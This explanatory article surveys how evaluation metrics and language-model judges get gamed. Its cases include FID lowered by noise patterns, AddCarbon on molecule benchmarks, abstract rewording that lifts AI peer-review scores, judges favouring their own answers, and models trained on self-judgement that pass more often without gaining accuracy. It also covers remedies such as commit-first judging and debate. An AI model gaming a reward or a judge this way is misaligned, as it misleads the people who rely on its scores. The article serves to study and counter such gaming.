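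The amount of optimisation also matters. In a stress test, Yang and colleagues made pMF-B's training steps 100 times larger and also optimised the Inception Score, an older metric that rewards sets of images that the Inception network classifies confidently and that span many classes. The Inception Score reached 660, compared with 232 for real images, and FID was 2.09, still better than at the start. But the six-space ratio rose from 13.70 to 50.66, and the images had unnatural colours and obvious artefacts. Reward models show the same pattern of overoptimisation.

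### Better scores for worse images

Two papers from August 2026 tried to lower FID without improving the images. *AdvFD* (Gao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) left pMF-B unchanged and searched for a single noise pattern to add to all its images, solely to lower FID. The pattern is plainly visible, yet it lowered FID from 3.31 to 2.56.

They found a similar weakness in an ordinary training run, where nobody was trying to spoil the images. When JiT-B was trained on FID, its Inception ratio improved by 29.4% between steps 50,000 and 75,000, while its CLIP ratio worsened by 8.5%.

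Chen used no generator, but started from 512 small squares of random noise and adjusted the pixels until the images' Inception features had nearly the same mean and covariance as those of a reference set of ImageNet photographs. The resulting images are unrecognisable, but their FID of 24.7 is better than the 58.6 of 512 real photographs. (The real photographs score much worse here than the 1.68 of the earlier benchmark mainly because there are only 512 of them.) The unrecognisable images also scored no worse than the real ones on KID, a common alternative to FID that uses the same features. The method worked on CIFAR-10 too, with an FID of 31.1 against 76.0 for real images.

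Such images are possible because FID uses only the mean and covariance of the features. Suppose again that a single feature has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 3 in real images, with values spread smoothly around the mean. If the feature is exactly 7 in half the fake images and exactly 13 in the other half, the fake set has the same mean and standard deviation, so its FID is zero. Chen proves that for every distribution with some spread, there is a different one with the same mean and covariance. A low FID therefore doesn't guarantee even recognisable pictures, although an ordinary generator is very unlikely to produce images like Chen's by accident.

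### Attempts at repair

Averaging over more networks makes a score harder to game, but Yang and colleagues caution that their ratio depends on which six networks the evaluator picks and still reduces the images to a mean and a covariance in each one. They also believe that some visible flaws go undetected by all the networks they tested, and they ran the human study partly to check that they hadn't just found "a broader but still hackable automatic metric".

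If the training loss includes some of the six networks, the average over all six partly measures what the model was trained to optimise. JiT-B trained with three of the networks in its loss has a six-space ratio of 5.53, but Gao, Zhou and colleagues report 8.45 when they average only the three networks not used in training.

Their own remedy adds a network that keeps learning. Training alternates between adjusting this network to increase the distance between real and generated images and adjusting the generator to reduce it. This may penalise flaws that the fixed networks miss. The learning network could increase the distance without revealing any new difference, because multiplying all its features by 10 multiplies the distance by 100. The researchers prevent this by rescaling the features so that those of real images always have about the same spread. Without the rescaling, JiT-B's FID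 rose to 10.69.

With this method, JiT-B's average over the three held-out networks fell from 8.45 to 6.03, and its FID fell from 1.00 to 0.79. The lower average is a real gain on networks that the training loss did not use, but it is still far above the 1.00 of real images. The evidence is Fréchet distances and sample pictures, with no human votes. Gao, Zhou and colleagues note that they tested only ImageNet pictures at 256 × 256 pixels, and that training with the method requires more computing resources.

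Chen responds with a statistical test. The evaluator computes a score comparing the real and generated images, then pools the images, shuffles the "real" and "generated" labels many times, and recomputes the score after each shuffle. If the two sets come from the same distribution, the labels are arbitrary and the original score should be similar to those from the shuffles. Chen's score, ZID, combines six measures of how similar the images within each set are to one another. The unrecognisable images scored 17.2, higher than in any of the 499 shuffles, while a second set of real photographs scored an unremarkable 0.86.

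Normally, a result more extreme than all 499 shuffles would give a p-value of 1/500, or 0.002. Chen cautions that the figure is only descriptive here, because a valid p-value requires independent samples and the method had tuned the unrecognisable images to the same photographs used in the test. The experiment also optimised FID, not ZID, so it doesn't show how reliable ZID would remain as a training target.

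ZID can also show whether the generated images vary too little or too much, which FID cannot. For the unrecognisable images, its components disagreed, and it indicated neither. FID was the better detector in some tests. When Chen removed two of the ten classes from CIFAR-10, FID with the same shuffling procedure detected the change in 93% of trials, and ZID in 85%. FID also did better on a collection of 200 classes with half of them missing.

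### What the distance is made of

In the opening example, the difference in means contributed 4 to the FID of 5, and the difference in spread contributed 1. Lee and Kim split the full FID into a sum of contributions from perpendicular directions in feature space. When they applied this to Stable Diffusion 1.5, which had an FID of 14.6 against COCO, one of the 2,048 directions accounted for 24% of the total. That direction runs roughly from cluttered scenes to simple pictures of a single subject, and the generated images were too far towards the simple end.

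The same direction accounted for two thirds of the rise in FID as the number of steps increased from 15 to 50. So FID on COCO got worse mostly because the pictures became simpler than COCO's, even as ImageReward rose. Whether simpler pictures are worse depends on what the evaluator wants from the generator.

The names of the directions are approximate. Lee and Kim matched each direction to a mixture of labelled concepts, and the match for the main direction had a cosine similarity of 0.74, where 1 is perfect. A direction built from the concept of simplicity alone accounts for only about two fifths of the rise. The photographic concepts matched the third-largest direction so poorly (0.17) that Lee and Kim switched to ImageNet's class names, which pointed to food.

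Researchers apply the same distance to other kinds of output by changing the network. The standard version for video uses features from a network trained to recognise actions. Lee and Kim made clips flicker by adding blur that changed from frame to frame. They found that the main direction related to flicker accounted for 2% of the distance, compared with 33% for the main direction related to the look of single frames. With a different video network, the figures were 47% and 6%, so flicker's effect on the distance depends heavily on the network.

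### One extra carbon atom

Chemists ran into a simpler version of the problem in 2019. *GuacaMol* (2018) is a benchmark for models that generate molecules, often as drug candidates. It tests how well a model learns to produce new molecules that resemble its training set, using five metrics listed in *De Novo Molecular Generation via Connection-aware Motif Mining* (2023). Validity, uniqueness and novelty measure whether the molecules are chemically possible, different from one another and absent from the training set. The other two measure how closely the generated set as a whole resembles the training data. One of them, the Fréchet ChemNet Distance, is the chemical counterpart of FID.

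A program that repeated molecules from the training set would do well on resemblance but fail on novelty. *On failure modes in molecule generation and optimization* (Renz, Van Rompaey and colleagues, 2019) shows that a tiny change is enough to do well on both. Its baseline, AddCarbon, inserts a single carbon atom into a known molecule. The result counts as new because the exact molecule isn't in the training set, and it differs so little from the original that the generated set's overall statistics hardly change. *An Empirical Critique of Molecular Generation Evaluation*, a summary of the paper, describes AddCarbon's benchmark scores as near-perfect. Renz and colleagues report that AddCarbon beat every model on *GuacaMol* except an LSTM, a type of neural network. They blame the permissive definition of novelty.

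AddCarbon shows that the scores couldn't distinguish the models it beat from a trick that involves no learning, though those models may still have been useful. It also gives later researchers a baseline to beat.

Since then, researchers have added checks on whether the molecules could exist in reality. *The Synthesizability of Molecules Proposed by Generative Models* (2020) estimated how many of 300 molecules from each of several generators could be synthesised. The share was about the same as in the generator's training data, and never higher. *Atomic Design Transformer* (2026) validates its molecules with xTB, a fast, approximate quantum chemistry method.

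The old scores are still used, but they are often so close to their maximum that they provide little information. *Atomic Design Transformer* reports that 98.9% of its stable molecules were unique and 99.8% were novel. In the same experiment, the number of atoms per molecule varied about twice as widely as in the training data, a flaw that neither percentage reflects. *PairIT* (2026), which modifies existing molecules to improve them, reports failures in more detail, sorting unsuccessful molecules by cause and marking any that duplicate the starting molecule. But if it marks only exact duplicates, a copy with one extra carbon atom would pass.

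## Scores from learned metrics and language-model judges

Choosing between two translations of the same letter requires a score for each one, which a distance between sets, such as FID, does not provide. *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2022) studies three metrics that score individual outputs. COMET-QE converts the source sentence and the translation into lists of numbers, which a network trained on human quality ratings turns into a score. Prism-src scores a translation by the average logarithm of the probability that an ordinary translation model gives to each word. QuestEval scores a summary by comparing answers from the source with answers from the summary.

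CLIPScore measures how well a caption fits a picture. It uses the image-text network CLIP to turn each into a vector (a list of numbers), and the score is higher the more closely the two vectors point in the same direction. An ugly or unrealistic picture can still score well if it fits its caption.

A judge model needs only written instructions, so evaluators can use the same one for essays, code or medical advice. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) compares three ways to use a judge. In direct assessment, the judge scores a single output, for example 7 out of 10. In pairwise comparison, it reads two outputs and picks the better one. In rubric grading, it decides whether an output meets each of several criteria, such as telling the patient to call an ambulance, and a program adds up the results. HealthBench, a test of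 medical chatbots, has 48,562 human-written criteria for 5,000 conversations. Some criteria subtract points for mistakes.

### When the metric is itself a generator

A translation system can score any translation y of a source text x as θ(x, y), and it searches for the y with the highest score. A reference-free metric M(x, y) takes the same inputs and also returns a score. Deutsch and colleagues conclude that the metric is a translation system too, because anyone can search for the y that maximises M. They infer that people can optimise the metric directly, that it is biased towards systems similar to the metric itself, and that it can penalise better ones.

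Searching for the highest-scoring translation can turn up a bad one. One German sentence says a man isn't ill but has a bad hangover. The German word for hangover also means tomcat, and a search using Prism-src's own model produced "he has only one powerful cat". This scored −0.4 on Prism-src, while the correct human translation scored −1.6 (values nearer zero are better). For COMET-QE, the researchers generated several translations with an existing system and kept the highest-scoring one, as some developers do in practice. On German to English, this beat the best COMET-QE score from a 2019 competition by 38%. But metrics that use references often rated the outputs of these searches as average or worse.

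To test for favouritism, the researchers used the output their search had found for each text as a stand-in reference, and scored other systems by their similarity to it. These similarity scores correlated with the metric's own scores at 0.95 for Prism-src, 0.92 for COMET-QE and 0.88 for QuestEval. Using the metric is therefore much like comparing every output with a machine-written one, so an output better than the stand-in loses points for being different. On German to English, only one competing system scored below the human translations on Prism-src. COMET-QE showed less of this bias, perhaps because it learned from ratings that also covered human translations.

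The evidence is limited because Deutsch and colleagues measured quality with reference-based metrics instead of human raters and tested only translation and summarisation. Some reference-free metrics did better than reference-based ones in a 2021 comparison. Both findings can be true, since a metric can rank ordinary outputs well and still give its highest scores to bad ones. Deutsch and colleagues recommend using reference-free metrics to understand how a system behaves, not as scores to maximise.

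The formal argument also applies to judge models, because a judge that is given only a prompt and an answer defines a score that someone can maximise. The argument doesn't show that a judge will give higher scores to its own answers. Prism-src uses the same probabilities to write and to score, whereas a chatbot doesn't write an essay by searching for the one it would grade highest. How much judges favour their own answers therefore has to be measured.

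### Preference for a model's own answers

A judge that always picks its own answer may do so because that answer is better. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) criticises early studies for missing this, since they could count a strong model as biased for always preferring its own answers to a weak model's, even when its answers were better.

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, avoid the problem by comparing different judges' rankings of the same answer. Eight current models each answered 620 clinical questions from US physicians, then ranked all eight anonymous answers to each question. The researchers measured bias by taking the average rank an answer received from the other seven models and subtracting the rank it received from the model that wrote it. If the others placed an answer fifth on average and the model that wrote it placed it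 second, the bias is 3. All eight models favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average, with a range from 0.32 for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Physicians have not finished checking the answers, so an author may sometimes be right and the other judges wrong. But that can't explain the whole effect, because the reported win rates imply that the judges gave their own answers an average rank of 3.4, while the correct ranks of eight answers must average 4.5.

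Showing the judges who had written each answer reduced the bias slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15 on a subset of 200 questions. Removing the grading criteria made little difference. Judges also ranked answers from their own model family 1.27 places higher than outside judges did, although this figure includes their own answers. Ansari and colleagues suggest that judges respond to a familiar style, format or way of reasoning. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) reports a similar preference among judges that can also process images.

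Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, found more mixed results among 20 mostly older models. Two other models, from OpenAI and Google, scored the answers to 100 prompts, and the researchers treated answers within 0.25 points out of 10 as equally good. Each judge then compared its own answers with equally good ones, seeing every pair in both orders. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer both times in 74.1% of pairs. When neither answer was its own, it chose a given answer both times in 43.4% of pairs. The difference between these rates, 0.307, is its bias score. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the opposite bias, with rates of 19.3% and 42.2% and a score of −0.229. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine disfavoured them and three showed no clear bias, and more capable models were not reliably fairer.

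Some of these biases could come from the two scoring models. If they overrated Claude's answers, Claude's answer would actually be the worse one in many of the "equal" pairs, and Claude would seem biased against itself even if it judged fairly. Underrating Claude's answers would have the opposite effect.

Exact criteria don't remove the bias either. Pombal and colleagues used criteria that a program can check and measured how often a judge marked a failed criterion as met. On a coding benchmark, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to make this mistake with its own programs as with those of unrelated models, but 97% of its verdicts were correct, so the bias affected few of them. On a test of following instructions, such as using no commas, 11 of 12 judges favoured their own outputs, but the effect was statistically clear for only two. The more subjective HealthBench criteria allowed more self-preference,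 which shifted some models' scores by up to 10 points.

On the instruction test, pairwise comparison produced more self-preference than rubric grading or direct assessment. A majority vote of judges from five families reduced the bias but did not eliminate it. Yang, Hu and colleagues had four strongly biased judges choose a winner on each of five criteria, then took the majority, which reduced the bias by 31.5% on average.

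### Order, length and agreement by chance

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on 2,391 human-rated comparisons between chatbot answers. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, so a judge with no preference for a position should choose the first answer half the time. Qwen 3 8B had the highest order bias, 0.192, which is the score a judge would get by choosing the first answer 69.2% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest, 0.002. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash had a bias of 0.125, although it gave almost identical verdicts in repeated tests.

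The same judge can behave differently on another task. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a bias of only 0.041 in that study. When it compared summaries in *BayesJudge* (2026), its verdicts in the two orders conflicted in 908 cases, and in 794 of those it chose whichever summary came second. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had 142 conflicts.

Evaluators can cancel a judge's preference for one position by having it compare each pair in both orders, but a verdict that changes with the order gives little information about which output is better. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), the original verdicts of four judges matched the reference on 47–51% of the pairs where the verdict changed, no better than chance, and on 60–69% of the others. It makes sense to count pairs with conflicting verdicts as ties.

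The evidence on length is less consistent. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation (at most about 0.01) between the difference in length and the verdict. But Ansari and colleagues found that doubling the length of the medical answers was associated with a rank 1.31 places better out of eight, even after controlling for the question, the judge and the model that wrote the answer. Longer medical answers may be more complete, and the judges were instructed to reward completeness. Neither study tested length directly by padding answers with empty text.

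Developers often validate a judge by how often it agrees with people, but some agreement is luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is how often the judge and the people agree, and p_e is how often they would agree by chance. If a judge agrees with people 85% of the time and chance would give 50%, κ is 0.35/0.5, or 0.7. Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with people on 84.9% of the comparisons, but its κ was only 0.511. Ties probably account for part of the difference, because the 84.9% figure leaves out comparisons that people called a tie.

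A good result on one benchmark may not carry over to another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges on these comparisons but twentieth on JudgeBench, whose items have objectively correct answers. Evaluators need to test a judge on their own task, and a small sample with trusted labels can also help correct its scores.

### Rewording a paper's abstract

AI judges already take part in scientific peer review. The detection company Pangram estimated that AI had entirely written 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites this figure and tests whether rewording only the abstract, about 3.5% of a paper's text, can raise the paper's score from an AI reviewer.

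Of 80 papers that conferences had rejected, about 38% received clearly higher scores after rewording. These papers gained an average of 1.31 points out of 10 when Gemini 3 Flash was the reviewer and 0.88 when it was GPT 5.4 Mini. These averages leave out the papers for which rewording failed, so the average gain over all 80 must be smaller. Scores for soundness rose more than scores for presentation, although the experiments were unchanged. Some rewordings exaggerated the paper's contribution, but others that kept the meaning also raised scores. The effect was weaker on 20 longer papers from *Nature Communications*, where rewording worked on four papers with Gemini and one with GPT.

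Ordinary rewriting by a language model also raises scores. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026), rewriting 60 ICLR papers raised their AI review scores by 0.45 points on average, though some of the edits were more than cosmetic. *Review Arcade* (2026) found that superficial automated edits raised the overall score of 36% of papers. In the same study, AI reviewers' scores correlated with human scores about as well as human reviewers' scores correlated with each other. Good agreement with human reviewers on papers as submitted is therefore weak evidence that AI scores are reliable for papers revised to raise those scores. People also attack AI judges deliberately, and some conferences treat this as misconduct.

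### Training a model on its own verdicts

Training a model on a judge's verdicts puts far more pressure on the judge than an author with one paper does. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured the result using school maths problems, which have known answers. A small model, Qwen3-4B, wrote four answers to each question and then judged its own answers. Training made answers like the accepted ones more likely and answers like the rejected ones less likely. There were two rounds of 128 questions each. The model had to answer without reasoning first, which kept its accuracy low. Zhou measured accuracy as a held-out metric, using an answer key that played no part in training or judging.

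On 1,319 test questions, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 71.6% to 93.8%, while the share that were correct went from 20.9% to 20.2%.

To see where the gap comes from, let a be the accuracy, f the false-positive rate and m the false-negative rate, which is the share of correct answers that the judge rejects. The judge accepts a share 1 − m of the correct answers and a share f of the wrong ones, so

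pass rate = a(1 − m) + (1 − a)f

Subtracting a from both sides gives

pass rate − a = (1 − a)f − am

Before training, a was 0.209, f was 0.651 and m was about 0.036. The formula gives 0.791 × 0.651 − 0.209 × 0.036, or 0.507, which matches the difference between 0.716 and 0.209. After training, f was 0.906, a and m had hardly changed, and the formula gives 0.716. The measured gap was slightly larger, at 0.735, because it is an average over three runs and the value of f comes from the most conservative of them. Nearly all of the gap comes from wrong answers that the judge accepted.

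Since f can't exceed 1, the gap can't exceed 1 − a. With an accuracy of 0.209, the gap could have reached 0.791, and it came close. When the model reasoned before answering, its accuracy was 0.836, which capped the gap at 0.164, and the measured gap was 0.086. The judge was still poor, accepting 54% of wrong answers after training, but there were few wrong answers. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, accuracy was 0.893 and the gap was −0.041, so the judge accepted fewer answers than were correct. A bad judge can therefore produce a small gap if the model being judged is good at the task.

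Zhou also ran the training with the answer key as the reward. The gap between pass rate and accuracy barely moved, and accuracy rose by about three percentage points, so the judge's verdicts caused the inflation. Length doesn't explain it, because the wrong answers that passed after training were shorter on average than those that passed before. The later answers were neatly written but had arithmetic errors, and such answers can fool people too.

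When Zhou repeated the experiment with a Gemma model, the effect appeared in three of five runs, where the pass rate rose without any gain in accuracy. In the other two, the pass rate did not rise. The effect can also occur without training. When a judge chose one of 16 programs for each programming problem, the gap was 0.588, up from 0.20 for a single program, but 29% of the chosen programs worked, compared with 27% for a single program.

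### Why three judges were not enough

A natural remedy is to accept an answer only if judges from different model families all accept it. Zhou tried this with three judges on the answers to the maths problems. The table gives the share of wrong answers that each judge accepted in one run.

| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the model itself) | 65.1% | 90.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 56.8% |
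| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% | 91.8% |
| All three | 43.8% | 55.2% |

If the judges made their mistakes independently, all three would accept 47% of the wrong answers after training (0.906 × 0.568 × 0.918). The actual share was 55.2%, close to the maximum possible, because the other two judges accepted nearly all of the 56.8% that Llama, the strictest judge, accepted. Averaged over three runs, the share was higher, at 65%.

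Zhou attributes this to judges assessing how plausible an answer looks when they are shown one. If every judge is more likely to accept a more plausible answer, a wrong answer that looks plausible enough will pass even a unanimous vote. Using the unanimous vote as the training reward raised the share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted from 41% to 73%. A larger Qwen judge that had no role in the training accepted 85% of them, up from 56%.

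### Committing to an answer first

Telling the judge to solve the problem itself didn't help much while it could see the answer, and it still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. When Zhou then required it to write down its own final answer before comparing the two, the false-positive rate fell to 1.2%, even though the judge could still see the other answer.

Under this rule, the judge accepts an answer only if it matches its own. A wrong answer passes only when the judge has made the same mistake, so the false-positive rate can't exceed the judge's own error rate. This judge solved about 93% of the problems when it worked alone, so the false-positive rate could be at most about 7%. Zhou also used a stricter version, in which the judge never saw the other answer, as the training reward. Over three runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. This prevented the inflation, but the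 model's accuracy at maths stayed roughly flat.

The method needs a judge that can do the task. When judges chose among 16 programs, committing first reduced the gap from 0.378 to 0.227 for a judge with 8 billion parameters. But it increased the gap from 0.588 to 0.637 for a judge with 1.7 billion parameters, which usually got the problems wrong itself.

*Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (Gozel, 2026) develops this objection. Gozel first examined the default judge prompts in eight widely used evaluation toolkits. Twenty-four of the prompts were for tasks where the judge could commit to an answer, but none made it do so first. Nine told it to reason step by step with the other answer in view, the approach that had failed in Zhou's test.

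Gozel then ran a search on four small programming tasks. In each of 12 rounds, a model wrote eight programs, and the search kept the two with the best scores. Half of each score came from visible tests and half from a judge, Claude Opus 4.8. One task was to merge number ranges that overlap or touch. In two runs, 90 and 93 of the 96 programs scored at least 0.8 out of 1 but failed hidden tests. The winning program wrongly merged the range 1–2 with the range 3–4, and the judge cited the faulty line as a reason for full marks. With commit-first judging, the number of such programs fell to zero in both runs.

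On another task, reading durations written as text, committing first increased the number of high-scoring programs that failed hidden tests from 37 and 41 to 50 and 75. The judge's own solution accepted badly formed durations and passed only two thirds of the hidden checks. In one run, the final programs also passed exactly two thirds of the checks, though their average score was 0.99.

These results are consistent with Zhou's ceiling, which is an average over many problems. On a problem that the judge gets wrong, an answer with the same mistake always passes, and a search can find such an answer. The evidence comes from only two tasks, because the model solved the other two from the start. Gozel reports that the rule the study set in advance for admitting tasks would have excluded all four.

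Developers can check a judge beforehand by having it solve the tasks and grading its solutions with hidden tests. This check cost Gozel 15 pence or less per judge. Claude Opus 4.8 solved the range-merging task in only one of three attempts, so its perfect record on that task may have depended partly on which solution it happened to commit to. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 solved it all three times, and even without committing to a solution first, it gave high scores to only 4 of 96 programs that failed the hidden tests. Neither judge solved the duration task in any attempt.

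### Judging without a single right answer

Gozel writes that committing to an answer in advance "has no clear meaning" for subjective tasks. A judge of poetry, for example, could write its own poem and accept only similar ones, but that poem would be a stand-in reference like those Deutsch and colleagues describe, and the judge would reject better poems for being different.

The judge could instead commit to criteria before reading any outputs. For summaries of the Yankee Stadium auction, it could list the facts that every summary needs, such as that the letters found no buyer. For a programming task, it could write tests. This would prevent a persuasive output from influencing the judge's choice of criteria. Zhou suggests both ideas but leaves them to future work. The judge would still have to apply the criteria, and Pombal and colleagues found that judges can be too lenient with their own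 outputs even when the criteria are exact. Committing to criteria also would not resolve a disagreement like that of the three psychiatrists, who had different ideas of good care.

Debate is another remedy, and it doesn't require the judge to solve the task. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained one model to play two roles on competition-style maths problems. As the generator, it wrote a solution, and as the critic, it argued that the solution was wrong. A weaker judge, which didn't change during training, read both and voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. The generator's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's was the remaining share.

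Without a critic, the generator's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, and the judge got worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. With a critic, the judge stayed about as reliable as it had been for much longer. Accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the reward came from the true answers. Accuracy also stayed near its peak as training continued, which matters more in practice than the slightly higher peak because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

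The critic can exploit the judge as well. In early trials without a length limit, its critiques grew much longer and it won almost every time, so the researchers capped critiques at 150 words. They acknowledge that the cap may also keep a critic from properly explaining a real error. They report that another 2026 study, on easier problems, found critics misleading the judge with false objections. Both studies used maths, so they don't show whether a critic would help with essays, which have no correct final answer.

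## Tracking metrics that the model is not optimised for

Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, trained an image generator solely to raise its CLIP score, which measures how well a picture fits its prompt. Every 100 steps they also recorded three scores not used in training. ICT also measures fit to the prompt, while HPS and HP predict which pictures people will prefer. The table gives each score's change from the original model.

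| Training steps | CLIP (optimised) | ICT | HPS | HP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | +0.03% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| 200 | +3.40% | +0.26% | −0.08% | −0.05% |
| 300 | +6.56% | +4.45% | −2.58% | −1.00% |
| 400 | +7.27% | +6.16% | −2.78% | −4.38% |

Up to step 200, CLIP rose while the other scores barely fell. Between steps 300 and 400, CLIP gained less than one percentage point, while the drop in HP more than quadrupled. A developer who logged only CLIP would have seen steady improvement. The falls in HPS and HP are a good reason to look at the pictures, but they don't prove that the pictures got worse, because both scores are proxies too. On two datasets of human choices, HP predicted the preferred picture 88.5% of the time and CLIP only 60.3%.

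To use this method, developers assign each metric one of three roles before training starts. A training metric supplies the reward or the loss, and a selection metric is used to choose among checkpoints (saved versions of the model), settings or samples. Both are optimised signals. A report-only metric is used for neither purpose, so it is a held-out metric, like the answer key in Zhou's experiment or the gold reward model in Gao and colleagues' overoptimisation curves. Developers log every metric at every checkpoint, starting with the untrained model, and look for the point after which the optimised signal keeps rising but the held-out metrics flatten or fall.

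A single fall in a metric may be noise. Suppose a developer tests each of 20 checkpoints for a fall at the 5% significance level, and the model's quality never changes. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A fall that lasts for several checkpoints, or that recurs when the developer repeats the run with a different random seed, is much better evidence of a real decline.

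Averages can also hide damage to some outputs. Ba and colleagues therefore measure the share of images that beat the baseline on every score (the joint domination rate) and the share that lose to it on every score (the joint collapse rate). With their training method, 48.0% of images beat the baseline on two scores and 17.1% on all four. If the trained model were no better than the baseline and the scores were independent, the expected rates would be 25% and 6.25%. Real scores tend to rise and fall together, so the rates expected by chance would be somewhat higher.

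### How a held-out metric loses its status

A developer who saw the table might reasonably stop early and keep the version from step 200. But the developer would then have used HPS and HP to choose the model, so their values at step 200 would no longer be independent evidence that it is good. The final report would need another metric that was not used to train or choose the model.

Picking the checkpoint with the highest score can greatly overstate its quality, even if nobody games the metric. Suppose 20 checkpoints are equally good, and a metric computed on a limited set of test prompts has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The highest of 20 normal draws averages 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest-scoring checkpoint appears about 0.9 points better than it is. With 60 combinations of learning rate, penalty and random seed, the gap is about 1.2 points.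 Checkpoints from one run are usually scored on the same test prompts and have similar errors, so the inflation is smaller for them.

Checking a held-out score repeatedly has the same effect, but more slowly. A researcher may check it after each experiment and drop the ideas that lowered it, without thinking of this as selection. Under Gallego's bound on inflation by feedback, with 1,000 randomly drawn test prompts and 50 checks that each reveal only whether the score went up, the inflation is at most 14% of the metric's range with 95% confidence. With no checks, it is at most 4%.

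A model may be chosen partly because it happened to do well on the prompts used to compare models. Testing it on fresh prompts removes that advantage, but only a different metric can reveal a flaw in the original metric, such as giving higher scores to longer outputs.

Ba and colleagues partly automate early stopping. During training, GPT-4o inspects the images for early signs of collapse, removes the reward model responsible and returns to an earlier checkpoint. GPT-4o's assessment of the images is therefore a selection metric, and using it again to measure final quality would be circular. The researchers also ran a human evaluation, in which people preferred the method's images in nearly 80% of comparisons.

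### Choosing translations with COMET

*Adding Chocolate to MINT* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) uses the term metric interference for tuning and evaluating a system with the same metric or a related one. In its main example, the translation model Tower-v2-7B wrote 20 candidate translations of each passage in an English-to-Chinese test. The researchers then used minimum Bayes risk decoding, which scores each candidate against the others as if they were reference translations and keeps the one with the highest average score. The baseline was greedy decoding, in which the model writes one translation by always taking the most probable next word or word fragment.

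They repeated the selection with four metrics (COMET, BLEURT, chrF and BLEU) and scored the results with nine, including these five:

- COMET is a network trained on human quality ratings, which reads the source, the translation and a reference.
- BLEURT is also trained on human ratings but reads only the translation and the reference.
- MetricX is a third such network, and predicts how serious the errors are, so lower is better.
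- chrF counts short sequences of characters that the translation shares with the reference.
- BLEU counts shared words and short phrases.

| Metric | Greedy decoding | Chosen by COMET | Chosen by BLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMET | 87.22 | 88.38 | 87.06 |
| BLEURT | 72.89 | 72.55 | 74.33 |
| MetricX (lower is better) | 1.40 | 1.30 | 1.29 |
| chrF | 43.23 | 39.75 | 38.91 |
| BLEU | 44.46 | 40.21 | 39.14 |

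Choosing outputs by their COMET score raised that score by 1.16 points. People would normally prefer a system with a gain of that size more than 90% of the time, though Pombal and colleagues expect this to be an overestimate because of interference. MetricX and most of the other learned metrics they tried also improved, but these gains may not be independent confirmation that the outputs are better.

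These networks tend to make the same mistakes because they learn from similar ratings and have similar designs. We can extend the earlier model of selection to show the effect. Let the first metric's score be q + c + e₁ and the second's q + c + e₂, where q is quality, c is an error that both metrics share, and e₁ and e₂ are errors specific to each metric. Suppose all four are independent standard normal variables. The first metric's scores then have a standard deviation of √3, and the highest score among 20 candidates averages 1.87 × √3, or about 3.2. Quality, the shared error and e₁ each contribute a third of this, or about 1.1. The second metric wasn't used to select the winner, but it still gives it an average score of about 2.2 because it includes the shared error. A metric without that error would give it about 1.1, which is its average quality.

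To measure the distortion in real scores, the researchers needed an improvement that didn't come from optimising for any metric. They used the improvement from Tower-v2-7B to its 70-billion-parameter version, both with greedy decoding. COMET and chrF agreed on the direction of change for more than 70% of the translations. When the change came from selecting translations by COMET, agreement fell to about 63%, and for about a third of the translations COMET rose while chrF fell. Translations whose chrF didn't change still gained almost 2 COMET points on average. Selecting by BLEURT distorted COMET scores in the same way, but less.

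The same pattern appeared in a 2024 translation competition, where COMET scores rose more than the human ratings justified. A Tower system that selected its translations by COMET ranked first in all 11 language pairs on the automatic metrics, but not in the human ratings.

Judge models are no safer to optimise for than other metrics. When Prometheus 2, a model trained to grade text, chose among Chinese-to-English translations, its own score for the chosen translations rose from 3.54 to 4.06, while their COMET score fell from 81.58 to 80.78.

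Interference is milder when a metric only filters the training data. Pombal and colleagues trained a small model on 80,000 examples drawn from 10 million. Choosing the examples with CometKiwi, a reference-free relative of COMET, instead of at random improved scores on all nine metrics and raised BLEU from 21.70 to 26.16. Since even the word-overlap scores rose, the filtering probably did help. But Pombal and colleagues also filtered with two other metrics, and on each of the three, the model trained on that metric's selection scored highest, so these scores don't show which filter is best.

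### Correcting the inflated score

Pombal and colleagues' correction, MintAdjust, needs no human ratings. They collect translations from a system that no metric helped to select, and score them with COMET and four other metrics. They then train a random forest, which averages the predictions of many small decision trees, to predict the COMET score from the other four. For the system whose COMET score is in doubt, they report the predicted score instead of the real one. Suppose ordinary translations with a certain combination of the four scores usually score 87 on COMET. They would report 87 for a selected translation with the same combination and a COMET score of 89.

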